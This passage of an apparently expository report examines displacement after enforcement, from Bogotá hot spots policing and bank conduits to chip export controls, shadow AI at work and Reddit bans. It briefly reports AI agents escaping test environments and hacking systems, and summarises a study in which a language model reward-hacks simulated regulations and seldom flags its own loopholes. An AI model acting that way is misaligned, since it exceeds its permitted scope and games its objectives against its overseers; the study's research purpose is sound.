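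How long the benefits last depends on which explanation applies. A fight that was prevented will probably not happen later, but a thief who overestimates the patrols can learn where they go, and a burglar can get to know a new neighborhood. If offenders stay put because they lack this knowledge, displacement should grow over time, and a study that lasts a few months could miss it.

### Where the studies don't look

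Most of this research looks for movement from one place to another nearby, so the low rate of displacement in policing studies mostly reflects that one kind. In a 2009 review of 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier, Guerette and Bowers found that only 5 percent of the checks for displacement looked for a change in the time of offenses and 14 percent for a change of target. Those checks found displacement in 36 and 33 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for checks on place. Researchers may have checked for changes in time or target mainly where they already suspected them, so these rates probably overstate how common such changes are.

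Even displacement to nearby streets is difficult to detect. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, point out that the median hot spots study has fewer than 30 treated places. Researchers usually look only one or two blocks away, about 100 to 150 meters, and some measure nearby crime only after the extra policing has ended. Blattman and colleagues also doubt the precision of the results in the reviews. In the 2014 review by Braga, Papachristos and Hureau, eight of the 13 estimates of effects on nearby areas had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if there were no effect, a result at least that extreme would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Studies this small should rarely produce p-values this low. Blattman and colleagues suspect that many of them used statistical methods that understate the uncertainty.

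### The Bogotá experiment

Blattman and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá on a much larger test. In 2016 the city selected 1,919 street segments with moderate to high crime and randomly chose 756 of them for extra patrols. For eight months, police spent an average of 77 minutes a day on each of these segments on top of the 92 minutes that comparison streets received. The city also assigned 201 segments to better lighting and cleaning, including 75 that were also assigned extra patrols. It hired no additional police, but because each patrol area had about 130 segments, each of the other streets lost only about a minute of patrol time a day.

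Blattman and colleagues then compared reported crime on streets within 250 meters of a treated street with crime on streets farther away. Reported crime fell by about 13 percent on streets with extra patrols and 18 percent on streets with better services, but neither fall was statistically significant. On streets near the extra patrols, crime rose by an estimated 0.017 offenses per street over the eight months, or about one for every 60 streets. A study with 30 hot spots could not detect a change this small. But 52,095 streets were near the extra patrols, so the estimated increase comes to 872 crimes. Including the changes from better services, the study estimated 101 fewer crimes on treated streets and 914 more nearby, a net increase of 813, or about 2 percent of all reported crime in the city.

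| Type of crime | Estimated citywide change | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crime | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property crime | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults | −60 | −159 to +43 |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the program increased crime. Its firmest result is that the program did not reduce crime by much. In the 2021 published version, Blattman and colleagues conclude they can rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 percent.

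The estimate of displacement is much less certain. Taken literally, it means that nine crimes appeared nearby for every one that disappeared from a treated street. Moving 101 crimes seems unlikely to produce 914, so much of the nearby increase may be statistical noise. The estimate also depends on the method. The estimated effect of the patrols on nearby crime became slightly negative when Blattman and colleagues counted how many streets with extra patrols were near each street, instead of only whether there were any. The experiment also doesn't rule out diffusion of benefits, because the average diffusion in earlier studies falls just inside the range consistent with the Bogotá data.

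The evidence for a difference between types of crime is somewhat stronger. Violent crime fell by about a quarter on streets with extra patrols and hardly changed nearby. Property crime fell by only about 7 percent on the patrolled streets and seems to have risen nearby. The difference between the citywide changes in property and violent crime has a p-value of 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who avoids a patrolled street still wants money, whereas someone kept out of a fight may no longer want one. The fall in violent crime was not significant in their other models of the effect on nearby streets.

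Results from a similar program in Medellín, with 384 treated hot spots, partly contradict this explanation. Car theft is a property crime and usually deliberate, but it fell both on the treated streets and on nearby ones.

The Bogotá experiment could also have missed some displacement. Official records include only about a fifth of the city's crimes, judging by a survey of residents, and Blattman and colleagues could not measure crime that moved more than 500 meters away. If much crime moved that far, they have underestimated displacement and overestimated how much the patrols achieved. Most of the streets also had less crime than the hot spots in American studies, with an average of about one reported crime a year.

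### Motives that outlast the patrol

Police do sometimes displace crime on a large scale. Blattman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Melissa Dell, who found that Mexican drug traffickers moved to neighboring municipalities when enforcement increased. They also cite an experiment in India in which drunk drivers took other roads when police set up checkpoints. Enforcement doesn't remove a trafficker's need to deliver drugs or a drunk driver's need to get home, just as it doesn't remove an importer's need to bring in goods.

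Importers and firms that evade tax also tend to know their alternatives. A company that files a tax return already knows about the line for "other costs", while a burglar may know little about houses across town. A company can also expect a new method of evasion to save it money every year, so it is worth paying to set one up. Someone who steals phones on a busy street has less to gain from each offense and may not plan beyond the next one.

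Some of the difference may also come from what researchers can measure. Customs records covered both of the importers' routes in the Philippines, but a count of burglaries on the next block would miss a burglar who has switched to check fraud.

The drunk drivers in India had far less money at stake than an importer does, but they switched anyway because they could easily take another road. This fits Yang's model, as did the corrected tax returns in Ecuador. But the model assumes that people still want to do what enforcement has stopped them from doing, and people who were kept from fighting in the street often no longer want to fight afterward.

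## Regulatory arbitrage in finance and in AI rules

Banks, like Yang's importers, still want to do business after a new rule takes effect. But they can often rearrange a transaction so that the rule no longer applies to it, which a smuggler can't do.

Regulatory arbitrage moves activity outside the scope of a rule, and unlike evasion it is often legal. An importer who declares half the true price has to hide the real invoice from customs, but a bank that moves loans into a separate company can describe the arrangement in its annual report. The regulator may know all about it and have no authority to stop it. "Unmonitored" can therefore mean outside the rule's scope as well as hidden from the regulator. A channel is often both, because a law that doesn't cover a firm usually doesn't require it to report anything.

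### Off-balance-sheet vehicles before 2008

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks generally find capital more expensive than borrowing, so they gain by holding the same loans with less of it. Under the international Basel rules of the early 2000s, the basic requirement was 8 percent of a loan's value, adjusted for risk.

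Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, describe how banks reduced that amount:

1. The bank set up a conduit, a separate company that existed only to buy and hold assets such as mortgages.
2. The conduit raised the money by selling short-term debt, known as commercial paper, mostly to money market funds. The assets typically ran for three to five years and the paper for 30 days or less, so the conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old.
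3. The bank guaranteed the paper, promising to repay investors if the conduit could not.
4. The bank worded the guarantee so that regulators would treat it as protection against a shortage of cash and not against bad loans.

Banks saved capital by giving conduits liquidity guarantees instead of credit guarantees. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay even if the conduit's assets defaulted, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank held the assets itself. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. US regulators required no capital for liquidity guarantees until 2004, and then a tenth of the normal amount. But banks defined default so that the conduit's commercial paper almost always came due before the assets counted as in default, which meant a liquidity guarantee also protected investors against bad loans.

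For $1 billion of loans that count at full value, the requirements work out as follows.

| Arrangement | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Loans on the bank's own balance sheet | 8% × $1 billion = $80 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $80 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US, before July 2004 | $0 |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US, from July 2004 | 10% × $80 million = $8 million |
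| Any conduit, Spain and Portugal | $80 million |

Most conduits also had a small credit guarantee covering 5 to 10 percent of their assets, so the saving was slightly smaller. Under the 2004 rule, a bank with $80 million of capital could back about $10 billion of conduit loans instead of $1 billion of its own. If the conduit loans lost 5 percent, the bank would have to cover $500 million.

Acharya and colleagues give several reasons to think banks set up conduits for this saving. Spanish and Portuguese banks, which could not reduce their required capital this way, sponsored none. Among large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their assets used more liquidity guarantees, but not more credit guarantees, which gave almost identical protection without the saving. Conduit growth stalled in late 2001, when American accounting authorities began to review such vehicles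 after Enron collapsed, and resumed in late 2004, after bank regulators confirmed the lighter treatment. Commercial banks' liquidity-guaranteed paper then grew from $500 billion to $900 billion by July 2007, while mortgage companies and other sponsors with looser capital rules had no such increase.

The accounting review itself led to more arbitrage. It produced a rule requiring banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets unless someone else bore the expected losses. Because historical default rates were very low, the expected losses were tiny, so banks sold that part of the risk to outsiders and kept the rest. Citibank restructured two large conduits this way and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

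At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits were slightly larger than its entire regulatory capital. In August, investors became worried about mortgages and stopped buying new paper. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The banks had to honor their liquidity guarantees, and every investor who had one was repaid in full. Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value.

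The capital rule therefore no longer reached the loans, but the banks still bore the risk. The evidence doesn't establish how much of the $1.3 trillion was displacement in the strict sense, meaning loans that banks would otherwise have kept on their own books. Other lenders might have financed some of the rest, and some might not have been lent at all.

### How much regulation explains

In the mortgage market, shadow banks are lenders that don't take deposits and so escape much of bank regulation. Their share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Stricter rules for banks could explain this, but so could better technology, since some of the fastest-growing lenders operated online. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much each contributed in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*.

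To isolate the effect of regulation, Buchak and colleagues used four changes that burdened some banks more than others, including higher capital requirements and the closure of a lenient supervisor. Banks cut lending more where the affected banks had been important lenders, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. To isolate the effect of technology, they compared online shadow banks with traditional shadow banks, which face similar rules. The online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest, so customers seem to have chosen them for convenience rather than price.

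Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the mortgage market and used it to attribute about 60 percent of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30 percent to technology. The local comparisons are good evidence that regulation displaced some lending. The 60 percent estimate is less certain because it depends on how the model represents borrowers' choices and lenders' costs.

A similar argument is under way about private credit, in which investment funds and other non-banks lend directly to companies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, put the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024 in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026). The FSB lists post-2008 bank regulation as one cause of the market's growth, along with low interest rates, the expansion of private equity and borrowers' demand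 for faster, more flexible loans.

Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, puts more weight on regulation. In *When Regulation Reshapes Markets*, a speech from May 2026, she said the Fed's own capital rules had pushed corporate lending out of banks. The Miami Herald's *Fed's Bowman warns on shift to $1.4T private credit market* reports from the speech that banks' share of corporate lending fell from 48 percent in 2015 to 29 percent in 2025, and that private credit makes up about 10 percent of American corporate borrowing. If both figures refer to the same total, private credit can account for at most about half of the 19-point fall, even if it started from zero, and bond markets or other lenders must have gained the rest.

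International data suggest a smaller role for regulation. *The global drivers of private credit* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, covers new private credit loans in 45 countries from 2010 to 2019. It compares the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each possible cause.

| Difference | Associated increase in private credit |
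|---|---|
| Banking system less able to meet demand for loans | 33% |
| Lower central bank interest rate | 12% |
| Stricter bank regulation | 7% |
| More indebted companies | 7% |

These are associations. More than 87 percent of private credit is in the United States, so an average across 45 countries may not describe the US market. Regulation could also be partly responsible for the first row if strict rules make banks less able to lend.

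### Better service and safer hands

Bowman told a Senate committee in February 2026 that non-banks compete with banks "without facing the same capital, liquidity, and other prudential standards" (Bloomberg Government, *Bowman Says Banks Need 'Flexibility' to Compete With Non-Banks*, 2026). Private credit funds are not legally bound by the same standards, but they still hold plenty of capital. In *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2024), Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein calculate that the median fund would have a capital ratio of 36 percent under bank rules. On $1 billion of loans that count at full value, this would be $360 million, compared with $8 million for a conduit under the 2004 rule. Holding less capital than banks is therefore unlikely to explain the funds' growth.

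Regulation may still give banks reasons to lend through funds rather than directly to companies. Chernenko and colleagues point out that bank loans to the funds get relatively favorable capital treatment because each fund pledges collateral worth more than it borrows. They also argue that banks prefer to lend to mid-sized companies through affiliated funds because holding a risky loan portfolio on their own books would bring regulatory and supervisory costs. Easing capital requirements on corporate loans would reduce the first incentive but might do little about the second.

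Some borrowers get a better service from private credit than from banks. Banks usually want collateral, which a software company may not have. In *Financing the digital economy*, Doerr (2026) writes that private credit helped finance the shift to digital business after 2020 by lending against cash flow and intangible assets. If banks would have refused these loans under the old rules too, regulation did not push them out of the banking system.

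The investors may also be better able to absorb losses. Most funds lock up their investors' money for five to eight years, about as long as the loans last, so investors can't all withdraw at once as they did from the conduits in 2007. Many of the investors are pension funds and insurers that don't need the money soon. Displacement of this kind could be benign in Barr and Pease's sense, leaving the financial system safer than if banks had made the same loans with depositors' money.

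It is less clear how much risk has left the banks. The FSB counted about $220 billion in bank credit lines to private credit funds, including amounts not yet drawn, but commercial data suggest the total could be more than twice as large. Some companies borrow from a bank and a fund at the same time, and more funds now let investors withdraw early. Authorities don't share a definition of private credit and have little data on individual loans. In October 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said private credit did not seem to pose additional risks for the moment, but that officials needed more information (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). The market has not yet gone through a long recession at its present size.

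### US chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, though it has changed the limits several times. Chinese developers have three main ways to make up for the missing chips, which differ in legality.

Smuggling is plain evasion. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the smuggling can be observed directly. Prosecutions give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips that a network had exported or tried to export. That would be roughly 5,000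 chips at around $30,000 each.

Renting computing power abroad is closer to arbitrage. If a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data center, no chip enters China, and chip export rules generally don't cover the rental. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that providers might need a license if they knew a customer would use the model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but this didn't affect most commercial rentals. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that one Chinese company had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia for training. These contracts are private, so it is hard to establish how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

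Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which can reduce the computing power a developer needs. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

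Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

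Even if the American official is right, export controls may not have displaced Chinese developers into distillation. A shortage of chips makes distillation more valuable, but developers with plenty of chips use it too, because it is cheap. Only the distillation that Chinese companies would not have done with free access to chips counts as displacement, and neither side in the dispute has estimated how much that is. Similarly, even 140,000 smuggled chips would be consistent with strong deterrence if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought far more legally.

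### Two exemptions in AI law

An exemption makes arbitrage possible, but it isn't evidence that arbitrage has happened. The European Union's AI Act exempts companies' research, testing and development of AI models before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption became important in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law doesn't cover such tests because of the exemption. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

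If those lawyers are right, the law has a serious gap, since a model can evidently do damage before its release. But developers tested unreleased models long before the Act existed, and they would do so without any exemption. Displacement would mean that the Act had led companies to keep models in testing for longer or to relabel ordinary use as research, and the disclosed incidents are not evidence of either.

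China published draft export controls on October 16, 2026. They list 23 AI technologies and would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but not from offering access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would also be exempt. If the rules take effect, a foreign customer that had planned to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers might use it over the internet instead.

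That would be displacement, yet the Chinese government might welcome it, because with online access the model stays on the provider's computers and the provider can cut off a customer. The commerce ministry has said it wants most AI technology to remain freely exportable. The exemption could also weaken the controls, because a foreign developer would need only online access to distill a Chinese model. There is little to measure yet, since the list is still a draft and many foreign customers were already using Chinese models online before it appeared. A useful study would need to record how customers access the listed models before the rules take effect, and compare those models with similar ones that the rules don't cover.

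### Language models that find loopholes

Finding a loophole has usually taken expert work, which is part of the fixed cost in Yang's model. AI could make the search cheaper. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model rewarded for doing well under a set of rules would find loopholes without being asked to.

The study used 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reproduced real regulations, on subjects from drug patents to airline tickets, as they stood before authorities or companies closed known loopholes. Twenty were invented rules with a planted loophole, and another 20 moved those invented rules to fictional worlds. An AI model received the rules, its role and the scoring system, and wrote a plan. A second AI model identified the plan's actions and predicted their outcomes, and plans with better outcomes earned more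 reward. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and later plans that broke that rule earned nothing.

On the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the loopholes that were later closed. Without reinforcement learning, the same model found 53.75 percent in the same number of attempts, so it already had most of the ability and the training added a modest amount. In the drug patent case, the model's first proposals matched reforms from 2003 and 2013, in that order, and its later proposals resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

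The real loopholes are public, so the model may have read about them before the experiment. The invented rules are a better check because they existed nowhere else. In those fictional worlds, the trained model found 52.1 percent of the loopholes, while repeated attempts without training found 60.6 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the trained model's lack of advantage to the simplicity of the invented rules, which contain only a few planted loopholes that any method soon finds. Memory of real cases is another possible explanation.

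Safeguards did little in these tests. The model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked it directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when the task was to earn a high score. When they asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. When they made the penalties in the scoring system up to 20 times as large, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones.

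The simulation leaves out much of what makes arbitrage difficult in practice. It had no courts that could reject a plan because it defeated a law's purpose, and companies did not have to pay lawyers to set one up. Another AI model judged whether each plan matched a known loophole. It agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases, but it sometimes counted plans that merely followed the rules as matches. Liu and colleagues treat the model's output as a list of possibilities for experts to check. Regulators could also use the list to test a rule before adopting it.

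In five of the real cases, Liu and colleagues closed loopholes one at a time for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding new ones, though its best scores usually came early. In the drug patent and credit card cases, the later plans followed the wording of each new rule but relied on the same underlying weakness, much as banks had kept the risk of a credit guarantee and called it a liquidity guarantee.

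## Shadow IT, private messaging and unapproved AI tools at work

Most people who use unapproved software at work only want to get their work done, whereas a bank that moves loans into a conduit does so to get around the capital rule. An employee who sends a large file from a personal account because the company's system rejects it usually has nothing to hide, and would happily use an approved service that worked as well. Shadow IT and shadow AI therefore differ from tax evasion and most crime in that the motive is legitimate and the employer often shares it. But a ban doesn't remove the motive, because the employee still has to get the file to the client.

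### Private messaging at financial firms

Some of the best records of this behavior come from American finance, where the law requires firms to keep employees' business messages. Rule 17a-4(b)(4) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers to keep all communications relating to their "business as such". That phrase dates from 1961 and the SEC has never defined it, according to the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. A separate rule covers investment advisers. Firms had long recorded calls on office phones, as Business Standard reported in 2022, but a message from an employee's own phone left no copy with the firm.

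The lawyers Choe and Patrone (2026) write in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* that for many years the SEC's recordkeeping rule effectively covered only communications formal enough to put on paper. In 2021 the SEC began applying it to text messages and apps such as WhatsApp. *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (SEC, 2021) describes the first case. Between January 2018 and November 2020, employees of the bank's securities business often discussed work by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm kept none of those messages. Employees did not hide this within the firm, and managing directors and other senior supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policy also used these channels.

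The investigation then widened, and other firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of their bankers and traders. The SEC (2022) charged 16 of these firms and reported that private messaging was routine at all of them. These messages showed investigators what happened in the unmonitored channel, which few enforcers manage to see. The SEC's announcement includes no estimate of how much business went through private phones, and it covers only firms that the SEC charged.

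The SEC kept announcing settlements for more than two years, including those in *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024), *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) and *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025). The table shows five of its announcements.

| Announced | Firms charged | Combined penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million |
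| September 2022 | 16 | More than $1.1 billion |
| August 2024 | 26 | $392.75 million |
| September 2024 | 12, one without a penalty | More than $88 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million |

The average penalty fell from about $70 million per firm in September 2022 to about $5 million in January 2025. By then the SEC was charging different kinds of firms, and nine of the 12 in the last group were investment advisers, so the drop isn't evidence that employees were texting less.

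In April 2026 the SEC (2026), under new leadership, counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. It called the campaign a misallocation of resources and said the cases had identified "no direct investor harm". This does not show that there was no harm, since missing messages also make harm harder to find.

The SEC has brought no similar group of cases since January 2025. Commissioner Mark Uyeda told investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritize cases involving only off-channel messages (Nicodemus, Compliance Week, March 2026). The SEC also put two proposals to change the record-keeping rules on its agenda for October 2026. One would clarify or remove the "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The other concerns investment advisers, and the law firm Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda*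 suggests it could specify which types of communication they must keep.

If the penalties deterred private messaging, it may now be increasing again. The number of SEC cases can't show whether it is, because the agency has largely stopped bringing them.

### Did recording cause the move?

Private messaging counts as displacement only if recording, or a rule that came with it, caused some of the messaging. Bankers might have texted clients anyway, because they text everyone else. The SEC investigated only periods after firms had begun recording official channels, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Other evidence could help distinguish the two explanations.

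| Evidence | If employees want convenience | If employees want to avoid a record |
|---|---|---|
| Content of private messages | Mostly routine | More sensitive than recorded messages |
| Similar employees whose messages nobody records | Text about as much | Text less |
| Firm supplies a recorded version of the same app | Private use falls sharply | Private use changes little |

A firm could run the last test as an experiment by giving the recorded app to randomly chosen teams, then checking a sample of personal phones in every team. Complaints about the official system would be much weaker evidence, because an employee who wanted to avoid a record could make the same complaints.

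Convenience seems to explain JPMorgan's case better than concealment, since people who are hiding something from their employer rarely do it in front of their supervisors. But employees could be open with colleagues and still prefer a channel that regulators could not read. When the SEC announced the case, Gary Gensler, then its chair, recalled that traders had used unofficial channels in the 2013 foreign exchange scandal.

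A lawsuit against the brokerage Arete Wealth Management contains more direct evidence of evasion. The SEC alleges that some of the firm's brokers used text messages to conceal that they were soliciting investors for an oil and gas offering, which turned out to be a fraud. In February 2026 a federal judge allowed the record-keeping charges to proceed. According to Choe and Patrone, the court noted that the brokers knew the firm prohibited texting and had texted to evade its review. Courts assume at this stage that the SEC's factual allegations are true, and the SEC has not yet proved them at trial.

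Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 11 wholesale banks for the FCA's *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025).

 

Eight of the banks reviewed by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported a total of 178 breaches of their own messaging policies over 12 months, and 41 percent of the breaches involved directors or more senior staff. The FCA relied on the banks' own figures and did not examine personal phones. It warns that a high number may reflect good detection, and that a breach of a bank's policy isn't necessarily a breach of the regulator's rules.

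Some of these banks search recorded conversations for signs of "channel hopping", where employees move the conversation to an unrecorded channel. A switch partway through a conversation is better evidence of avoidance than private texting alone, though the client may have asked to switch. Two banks also look for employees who use the approved apps much less than their peers, since those employees may be messaging elsewhere.

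Recording can push employees into unmonitored channels even when they don't mind being recorded. Suppose a bank blocks WhatsApp on work phones because it can't archive the messages. A banker whose client uses only WhatsApp will have to use a personal phone. The banker does this for convenience, but the record-keeping rule still caused the move by making the official channel less useful. Faulty recording systems can have the same effect. The FCA found that some banks' suppliers had outages and lost data, and it notes that poor service can discourage employees from using recorded channels.

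Discipline doesn't always solve the problem. The investment bank Qatalyst had punished employees who broke its messaging policies, according to Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024), but the SEC still found its monitoring insufficient. When the SEC charged Qatalyst in September 2024, it imposed no penalty because the firm had reported itself and made substantial efforts to comply. Two commissioners dissented from the decision to charge Qatalyst, arguing that firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance".

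### When following the rule takes too long

Security researchers have studied the same problem with passwords, file access and other everyday controls. Their work suggests that employees often break a rule because following it takes too much time or effort.

A simple calculation shows why time matters. Suppose the approved way of sending a file takes t minutes longer than a private one, an employee sends n files a week, and the private account takes F minutes to set up. After w weeks, the private account has saved time overall if

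w × n × t > F.

If the approved system adds 10 minutes to each of six files a week, a private account that takes 30 minutes to set up saves more time in the first week than it took to set up. If the system adds one minute to each of two files a week, recovering the setup time takes 15 weeks. The setup time acts like the fixed cost, F, in Yang's model. An employer can raise F by blocking private services, or lower t, the time added per file, by improving the approved system. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment and any concern the employee has for security.

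Anne Adams and Angela Sasse made an early case for this view in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999). They collected 139 responses to a questionnaire about passwords, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 employees there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. People who had many passwords, or had to change them often, found them harder to remember and took more shortcuts. Adams and Sasse also found that employees knew little about the threats the rules were meant to prevent, so the effort of following the rules was not the only cause of the shortcuts.

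For *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Iacovos Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Sasse later analyzed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. They describe employees who care about security but believe they can't follow the official policy and still do their jobs, so they devise their own precautions, which the researchers call "shadow security". These precautions may be weaker than the official ones, and security staff usually don't know about them. The researchers recommend that companies study these workarounds, not just try to eliminate them, to find out which rules are impractical.

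Neither study measured how much workarounds increase with each extra minute it takes to follow a rule. Both relied on employees' self-reports, and people may prefer to blame an inconvenient rule than admit to carelessness. The studies support the idea that workarounds increase as rules become more inconvenient, but they can't be used to predict how many employees will break a particular rule.

### Unapproved AI tools

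Shadow AI is easy to adopt because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot, often for free. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the consulting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, almost half said they had used it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into public tools, and 57 percent said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

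Like most surveys on the subject, this one measures how common unapproved use is but does not show that bans caused it. Only 40 percent of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so many of those who hid their use may have had no ban to avoid and may instead have worried about looking lazy or replaceable. A better test would compare private use before and after a ban, ideally alongside a similar group that faced no ban.

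Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed a comparison of this kind, although it applied to a whole country. The data protection authority acted against the provider, OpenAI, and did not threaten users with penalties. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italy with other European countries. Google searches and network data indicated a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

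Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. The recovery could mean that programmers soon regained access to ChatGPT or that they went back to working without it. The finding on output is also uncertain because their later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users had different results. In that study, the block briefly raised the output of less experienced programmers and reduced experienced programmers' productivity on routine tasks. The evidence that some people looked for a way around the block is stronger than the evidence on how much work they did that way. An employer's ban might also deter more people than Italy's block did, since an employer can dismiss those who break it.

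Employers can also supply their own tool. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Where employers encouraged the use of AI chatbots, 83 percent of workers had used them, compared with 47 percent where employers did not. The 47 percent includes people whose employers allowed chatbots or had no policy, so it does not measure shadow AI. Employers may also be more likely to encourage AI where it is most useful, which would explain part of the difference.

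More use of an approved tool doesn't necessarily mean less use of private ones. Suppose employees send 1,000 requests a week to private chatbots. The company then introduces its own chatbot, and employees send 2,500 requests a week to that and 400 to the private ones. Private use has fallen by 600 requests, but the company's log would show the same 2,500 requests if private use had stayed at 1,000.

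In a British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, reported in 2025, about 20,000 civil servants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A saving that large gives employees a good reason to use the approved tool, but the figure doesn't show how many had been using a private chatbot or whether they stopped. The messaging cases suggest that some would keep using one. The FCA found that banks were offering more approved apps, yet most still recorded breaches.

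### What the employer loses

When employees move to private tools, the employer loses its record of what they did. JPMorgan often failed to search personal devices when investigators asked it for documents. The SEC said this delayed its access to evidence and in some cases permanently prevented it. A company may also need these records to defend itself in a dispute with a client.

The employer also loses control over its data. In 2023 Samsung restricted generative AI on company devices after discovering that engineers had uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that the company worried that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete. The contract for an approved service can limit how long the provider keeps the data and what it may do with it, but the employer has no such agreement for an employee's personal account.

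Mistakes also become harder to correct. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 56 percent of employees who used AI at work said it had led them to make mistakes, and 66 percent said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. A manager who knows that a chatbot drafted a report can ask for the figures to be checked and warn other teams about the same error. If the employee hides the chatbot's role, the manager has no particular reason to check. Similarly, when employees secretly bypass a security rule because it takes too long to follow, the security team sees few violations in its log and nobody tells it that the rule needs fixing.

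## How banned users and AI misuse move between platforms and models

When a website or an AI company closes someone's account, that person can give up or go to another provider. Migration is displacement to another provider, as when a banned forum reopens on its own website. Researchers have measured migration best in online communities, because they can count public forum posts before and after a move.

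### Banned communities

In mid-2015 Reddit, a site of user-run forums, closed several of them for harassment. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied two, one devoted to ridiculing fat people and the other to racist abuse. They paired each of 25,558 accounts that had posted there with a similar account from forums that Reddit might have closed but did not, and compared how the two groups changed after the bans. They needed a comparison group because activity was falling across Reddit that summer, partly after a dispute over an employee's firing.

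To measure hate speech, Chandrasekharan and colleagues listed words that were much more common in the two forums than elsewhere on Reddit and kept only those that people used mainly as abuse.

| | Fat-shaming forum | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that stopped posting on Reddit | 21% (matched accounts: 10%) | 19% (matched accounts: 16%) |
| Accounts deleted | 12% (matched accounts: 11%) | 21% (matched accounts: 13%) |
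| Change in hate words among those who stayed, relative to matched accounts | −91% | −81% |

Members who stayed on Reddit posted about as often as their matched counterparts. Many became more active in other Reddit forums, but the use of hate words there did not increase significantly. Members also opened copycat forums, which Reddit closed or which died out within weeks.

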